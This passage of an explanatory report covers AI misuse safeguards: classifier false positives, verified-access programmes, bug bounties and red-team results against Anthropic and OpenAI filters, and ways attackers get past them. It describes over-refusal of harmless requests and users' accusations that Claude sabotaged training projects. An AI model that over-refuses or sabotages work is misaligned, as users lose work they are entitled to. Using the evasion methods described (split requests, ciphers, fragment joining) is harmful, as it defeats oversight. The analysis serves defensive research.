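On 7 August, Anthropic announced a narrower version of the classifier. It had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, the new version blocked 85% fewer biology requests. People asking about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork should notice the difference most, since requests about dual-use research still fall back to Opus 5.

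Calculating the new overall rate from the 85% cut requires knowing what share of the original fallbacks concerned biology. If biology had caused half of a 5% rate, and no session had fallbacks of both kinds, the total would have dropped to about 2.9%. In August, Anthropic described the 85% as a cut in biology-related fallbacks across its products. In September, its *Made with Fable 5.1* applied the figure to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The second description is narrower and implies little change for working scientists.

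With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Part of the reduction came from a rule change that lets the model look for software vulnerabilities, but not write exploits for them. A filter can have fewer false positives because it has become more accurate or because the provider now permits more, and only the first is a technical improvement. Fable 5.1's safeguards were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin because the model had become better at hacking.

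### Security researchers and biologists

An average false-positive rate can hide how much the rate varies between topics. In 2025, Sharma and colleagues noticed that their classifiers' false-positive rate rose more on chemistry questions than on general traffic. Fable 5 later made the problem much more visible.

Vals AI, a company that tests models, ran Fable 5 with fallback turned on, so that Opus 4.8 answered whatever Fable's filters blocked. It then recalculated the scores, counting every blocked question as a failure. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the overall score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. The filters had therefore blocked at least 37% of the GPQA questions. A chemist could have been blocked every few minutes even if a typical customer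 never was.

Security researchers complained within days of the launch. *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, reports that tasks as simple as analysing code set off the filters, which the researchers believed were reacting to keywords. Some considered this enough reason not to use the model. The complaint is plausible. Anthropic's classifiers are trained models rather than word lists, but such models can still learn to rely on alarming vocabulary, which defenders use as well as attackers.

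Anthropic also lost business because of the blocks. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests to different models, as saying that customers wanted to depend less on Claude partly because of the interventions. Anthropic had told Axios in June that it was starting conservatively and working to improve the safeguards over time, and the August and September changes did improve them for everyday users.

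A more accurate classifier would only partly help professionals, because Anthropic blocks much of their work on purpose. Its August announcement gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A drug designer and a poisoner might ask for help with that step in identical words, in which case no threshold could separate their requests and the provider would need to know something about the person asking.

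Anthropic addresses this tradeoff with verified access. Under its Cyber Verification Program, security teams can apply for models with looser restrictions on defensive work. The Life Sciences Verification Program does the same for biologists and drug developers and leaves the other safeguards in place. By Bayes' rule, if vetted applicants are a hundred times less likely than other users to mean harm, a suspicious request from one of them is about a hundred times less likely to be malicious, so the provider can allow much more before blocking becomes worthwhile.

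The programmes arrived more slowly than the restrictions. In June, Anthropic said some biomedical researchers could join a biology programme within weeks. At the end of August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* announced the first participants, while other researchers in biology and chemistry were still limited to Opus-class models. Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, was at first available only to a set of US organisations. By November, life scientists and security teams could apply for its successor, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

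Since Anthropic gives Mythos to vetted organisations, a student or an independent researcher may find it hard to qualify. Vetting also gives attackers a reason to steal verified accounts, which have looser rules. Still, the professionals' complaint is fair, because they bore most of the burden of a cautious launch, and for several months most of them had no way to prove that their work was legitimate.

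### How each layer errs

When a filter wrongly blocks the novelist's night-shift scene, the novelist loses the whole scene, including the foreman. A trained model that is slightly too cautious may still write the scene and leave out only a harmless detail about the reactor, which the novelist might not miss.

Rerouting falls between these two. On GPQA Diamond, Opus correctly answered at least 37% of the questions after Fable's filters had blocked them, so a user who only wanted the right answer would have lost little. If being rerouted annoys an honest user a tenth as much as being refused, a provider can reroute ten times as many honest requests as it could refuse for the same total annoyance. But the loss is larger for someone who chose Fable because Opus could not do the job.

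The filter's mistakes are easier to count than the trained model's. Each block leaves a record with a time and usually a category, so reviewers can check a sample to see how many were justified. People can also count a trained model's refusals of harmless requests, such as the three in ten that GPT-5.4 refused in OpenAI's tests. Vague or incomplete answers are much harder to classify, because they may reflect caution, a gap in the model's knowledge or an ordinary error.

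A dispute in November 2026 shows how this uncertainty can damage trust. Several users accused Claude of deliberately spoiling their machine-learning projects. As evidence, one developer posted a comparison between a model that Claude had looked after for 24,000 training steps and one that Google's Gemini Neon had trained for 4,000, according to KIberblick's *Claude als Saboteur?* (2026). Anthropic denied training Claude to sabotage work and blamed excessive caution. One such comparison cannot show whether the cause was sabotage, caution or a mistake, but Fable's hidden restriction in June had given users a reason to suspect sabotage. With a visible filter, they could at least have checked whether it had been triggered.

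A harmless request has to get past both layers, so their false positives roughly add up. If the model wrongly refuses 1% of harmless requests and the filter stops a different 0.5%, 1.5% are blocked in total, and eliminating the filter's false positives would still leave two-thirds of them blocked. A provider should measure both layers on the same traffic, and separately for groups such as chemists and security researchers, before deciding which one to loosen.

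## Testing the safeguards against attackers

Providers can see from ordinary traffic how often their safeguards block honest users. But that traffic contains few attackers, and attackers change their methods when blocked. Providers therefore use red-teaming to find weaknesses before attackers do.

### Weaknesses and their defences

An attacker can split a harmful request into pieces that each look harmless. Within a single conversation, the main defence is the exchange classifier described earlier, which can catch the pieces as the model puts them back together. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that the reassembled text often resembles the ciphers that Anthropic had already trained its input classifiers to block.

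An attack split across several conversations is harder to catch, because checking any one conversation covers only part of it. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI runs automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations. For Astra, OpenAI also gave its monitors more context on users it considers high-risk.

Attackers can also have the model disguise its answer, for instance in a code or with substitute words. Many disguises, such as Base64 (a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits), need no key, so a developer can train an output classifier on such text directly. Other disguises can be understood only with the prompt's instructions, so the developer also needs an exchange classifier.

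Harmful text can also reach the user before the filter has enough text to recognise it. A release buffer guards against this by holding text back long enough for the filter to check it, while refusal training and prompt checks act before the model produces any harmful text.

An attacker who gets a few words from each blocked attempt can keep trying and join the fragments. Shorter leaks slow this down, but the best defence is to monitor the account as well as each answer. When an account crosses a risk threshold, OpenAI may review it more closely, move it to stricter blocking, restrict its access to biology or cybersecurity capabilities, or ban it. A company that serves many people through OpenAI's API can attach an identifier for each end user, so OpenAI can act against one user without cutting off the rest. An attacker with many accounts can still spread the attempts across them.

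Streaming also exposes honest users to eavesdroppers. Encryption hides the words of an answer but not the size and timing of the packets that carry it. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) used these patterns to pick out questions about the legality of money laundering from thousands of unrelated ones. For 17 of the 28 models they tested, the area under the precision-recall curve was above 98%. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) inferred which of six kinds of request a user had made with 76.7% accuracy, where guessing would give 17%. The usual remedies, sending tokens in batches or padding the packets with random data, help only partly. In McDonald and Bar Or's tests, batches of five tokens lowered the area under the curve from 98.2% to 94.8%, and random padding lowered it from 97.5% to 92.9%. A release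 buffer already sends text in batches, so it provides some of this protection without adding delay.

### Anthropic's 2025 bounty programme

Anthropic tested its first Constitutional Classifiers with a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the flaws they find. It ran the programme with HackerOne, a bug bounty company, and invited 405 of 800 applicants, including academics, experienced red-teamers and motivated newcomers. Sharma and colleagues count 183 participants as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered at least three blocks. Using usage logs and participants' own reports of their hours, the researchers estimate that participants spent about 4,700 hours in total, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400. The self-reported hours may make this estimate too high.

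The task was to find a universal jailbreak that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to \$15,000 per report, depending on how many of the questions the jailbreak got answered, and described the system's architecture to the participants. For most of the programme, participants could submit a second time after learning which of their answers had passed.

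A language model graded the answers. For each question, Anthropic collected answers from a helpful-only model and turned them into a list of key facts. An answer passed if it scored at least half the helpful-only model's average.

None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, excluding the one report that depended on the 128-token software fault. Nine reports passed on more than six. Under a stricter rule that required as much detail as the helpful-only model gave, no report passed on more than five, and the best participant reached six by combining several reports.

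The questions varied widely in difficulty. Only four reports passed on the hardest question, compared with more than 30 on the easiest. A tester who used only two or three questions could therefore make the same safeguard look strong or weak, depending on which ones they chose.

Participants tried role-play, slow escalation over many turns, codes, text hidden in images and help from other language models. The methods that scored best mostly exploited the grading. Some participants reworded a question until it sounded harmless, and others drew out very long answers, which earned points for their length. Sharma and colleagues believe many of these answers would help an attacker much less than their scores suggest. Among the successful reports, they found none of the well-known universal jailbreaks that work on unfiltered models even when the request is openly harmful.

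To estimate what partial success is worth, Sharma and colleagues model a weapons project as a series of steps. They assume that the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets partial information. If a project has ten steps and the chances are independent, the attacker gets detailed answers to all of them with probability

$$0.6^{10} \approx 0.6\%.$$

The assumption that the steps are independent matters a lot, because a jailbreak that works on one step may well work on the next. Partial information may also be enough for someone with some training.

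The programme had other limits. The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so the results show that a strong defence is possible, but not that it is commercially viable. The programme also paid participants once an answer reached half the detail, so they had no reason to look for a more powerful attack. They attacked a chatbot using a fixed list of questions, whereas an agent that reads files and runs tools gives an attacker many more places to start.

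### How much each layer contributed

Sharma and colleagues then took a random tenth of the participants' queries and ran them against versions of the system with different layers.

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None (helpful-only model) | about 16% |
| Refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training, input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

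Refusal training stopped about one in eight of the attacks that worked on the unprotected model. The input classifier stopped six in seven of the remaining attacks, and the output classifier stopped three in four of those that got past both.

These ratios don't measure the general strength of each layer. The researchers added the output classifier last, so it faced only the attacks that had got past the input classifier, and the table doesn't show how well it would have worked alone. The figure for refusal training is for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and training has improved since. In OpenAI's tests without filters, Astra refused 91.5% of cybersecurity jailbreaks.

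The 16% in the top row is also surprisingly low for a model with no safety training. This is probably because participants had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the filters, so even a fully cooperative model often gave answers that contained little of what the grader checked for.

A second test used automated attacks against Anthropic's improved classifiers for chemical weapons content. The researchers combined known jailbreaks, new ones from their own red-teaming, and text transformations such as ciphers and translation. They set aside 5,681 attacks built from techniques they had not used to train the classifiers. These attacks succeeded 86% of the time with refusal training alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers. No single technique got answers to all ten questions in the test.

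The 86% and the 14% are both success rates for attacks on a Claude model with refusal training and no classifiers. They differ so much because Anthropic selected the attacks differently. For the automated test, it kept only attacks that had worked on a helpful-only model, while the sample from the bounty programme included all the failed attacks. Success rates from two red-teaming studies are therefore hard to compare unless both filtered their attacks the same way.

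In February 2025, Anthropic also invited the public to attack a demonstration version in a challenge with several levels. Four people passed every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Testers in the earlier programme had spent thousands of hours without finding one, so a failure to find a universal jailbreak in that kind of test is weak evidence that none exists.

### Four designs under attack

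For *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic tested four successive designs the same way, now with eight questions. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail a model without safeguards would give.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
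| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.87 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.89 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.88 |
| Probe, then text classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.51 |

Four of the 13 vulnerabilities in the oldest design were universal at the half-detail standard, meaning they worked on all eight questions. They took an average of 27 hours to find. The exchange classifier had one universal jailbreak, which took 100 hours to find. Testers found none in the probe-based system in about 1,700 hours, and its single high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find.

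No jailbreak from the cascade's bounty programme got answers to all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give, but this standard excludes jailbreaks that got only half that detail. According to a footnote, expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. A bounty programme measures what its participants can do in the time they choose to spend, and a determined group with better tools may do more.

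The table supports the move away from separate classifiers reasonably well. Together, the three newer designs had eight high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the rate of the oldest design. The ranking among those three is much less certain. If the probe-based system were as vulnerable as the exchange classifier, testers would find an average of 1.75 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and they would find one or none nearly half the time. The final system clearly achieved a similar level of protection with far less computation.

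The rate per attempt is also an imperfect measure. Testers made about 114 attempts per hour against the probe-based system, so many were probably automated. A script that sends a thousand slight variations of a failing prompt makes a system look safer without testing it much. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the way it paid participants when it tested the cascade.

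### The capability that attackers lose

A jailbreak that gets past every filter can still make the model's answers less accurate. To measure this loss, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on the GPQA Diamond science questions under two attacks that split up the request and disguise the answer. The model answered 74.2% of the questions correctly without an attack, 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other.

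Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The more damaging attack removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the milder one removed about half.

This loss is an obstacle for a novice, who can't tell which answers are wrong. A few confident errors could ruin a project with many steps. But the loss differed greatly between the two attacks, and Cunningham, Wei and colleagues expect that attackers can find others with a smaller loss. A designer should treat the loss as extra protection that may disappear, and should measure how useful the model remains under each jailbreak.

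### What testers found in GPT-5.6

OpenAI ran that kind of test on GPT-5.6. Its automated search for universal jailbreaks used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on one A100 graphics processor. OpenAI then tried the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks in which the attacker has to get past the safeguards across hundreds of tool calls.

With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With blocking on, the attacker succeeded on 10.0% of tasks during OpenAI's first internal campaign. OpenAI used the results to strengthen its safeguards, and the success rate dropped to 0%.

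That zero shows that OpenAI fixed a flaw it knew about. It doesn't measure how well the safeguards would work against an attack OpenAI hadn't studied.

OpenAI concentrates on universal jailbreaks because a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of turns. If a filter misses one harmful turn in five, and each miss is independent, an attacker who needs ten harmful turns in a row would get through about once in ten million tries. A universal jailbreak removes this protection, because if it gets the first turn past the filter, it will probably get the next nine past too.

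Four private red-teaming organisations also tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month, starting on 3 June 2026. They combined human experts with automated methods, and OpenAI says it mitigated everything they found before launch.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had more troubling results. It found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in each of several rounds of testing, although OpenAI made repairs between rounds. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. AISI often developed the jailbreaks in only hours, and they seemed to leave the model's abilities intact on public tests of offensive cybersecurity. OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate each one, but AISI expects more testing to turn up similar jailbreaks.

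OpenAI gave AISI information that an ordinary attacker would lack. AISI could read the safety reasoner's chain of thought and the exact wording of the policy, and it was told in real time how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. A tester who knows these things can find out why an attack failed and change only the part that caused the failure. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated cost of \$14,000, and AISI's extra access may explain part of the difference.

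AISI had more access than a criminal would, so its hours are a poor estimate of how long a criminal would need. The findings still matter because the weaknesses exist whether or not the attacker has a policy document, and an outsider can get some of the same feedback by noting where the stream pauses or stops. Generous access also helps testers find more flaws for the provider to fix before launch, which is the main reason to run such tests.

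### Whether the layers fail together

OpenAI's monitor runs alongside the model's own refusals and can catch a harmful exchange at the prompt or in the generated answer. OpenAI measured the monitor's recall on the deliberately difficult collection mentioned earlier. The collection included borderline cases from real traffic, conversations that OpenAI's investigators wanted the system to catch, and synthetic examples of behaviour not seen in production.

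If the prompt check catches a share $a$ of harmful cases and the answer check catches a share $b$, and the two fail independently, then together they catch

$$1 - (1-a)(1-b).$$

For biology, $a$ is 87.7% and $b$ is 89.7%, so both checks would miss $0.123 \times 0.103$, or about 1.3%, of cases. The table compares the predictions with the overall recall OpenAI measured.

| Subject | Prompt recall | Answer recall | Together, if independent | Together, measured |
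|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 98.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 94.9% | 80.6% |

In both subjects, the system missed about four times as many cases as it would have if the two checks had failed independently. The prompt check caught 87.7% of biology cases overall, but only about half of those the answer check missed. For cybersecurity, it caught only about 4% of the cases the answer check missed. If these figures are right, the prompt check added almost nothing to cybersecurity recall on this collection. It could still be worth running, because blocking a prompt stops the model before it generates any of the answer.

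OpenAI doesn't say whether the prompt, answer and overall figures come from the same examples, which weakens the comparison. If the prompts and answers came from different collections, part of the gap could be due to one collection being harder than the other.

Some gap is likely in any case, because some attacks are harder to recognise than others at every stage. Suppose each check catches all the obvious cases, which make up four-fifths of a test, and 40% of the rest, independently of the other check. Each check then has a recall of 88%, and the formula predicts a combined recall of 98.6%. The true combined recall is 92.8%, because both checks' misses fall among the same hard cases.

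OpenAI's checks on prompts and answers also share components. Each sends a conversation to the safety reasoner only if a topic classifier flags it, so disguising the topic can defeat both checks. An error in the reasoner's policy could also affect both.

Layers are more likely to fail separately when they work from different information. This is one reason to pair a text classifier with an activation probe, as Anthropic does. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers for a similar reason. But the recall figures cover only the monitor, so they can't show whether the separate training worked.

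A provider can test this directly by running one set of attacks against each layer with the others switched off, recording which layers catch each attack, and counting the attacks that get past all of them. If that number is several times what the formula predicts, the layers share a weakness, and another layer of the same kind will probably add little. The provider should then repeat the test with attackers who face the complete system, since they will look for prompts that defeat every layer at once.

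### Holding back a model until its filters improve

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presented this as one of several voluntary steps to slow AI development. As Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Amodei wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause, which pushed back some launches, is separate from the delay of at least six weeks to Anthropic's next model, which Amodei announced in the same essay.

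Delaying the release could make sense even if Anthropic's filters had not become worse, because a miss does more damage when the model behind the filter is more capable. A miss rate that was acceptable for one model may therefore be too high for its successor. Anthropic could have lowered the blocking threshold, as it did for biology when it launched Fable 5, but that would again have blocked more requests from honest users. The delay gives it time to build a more accurate classifier instead, but it loses sales while it waits.
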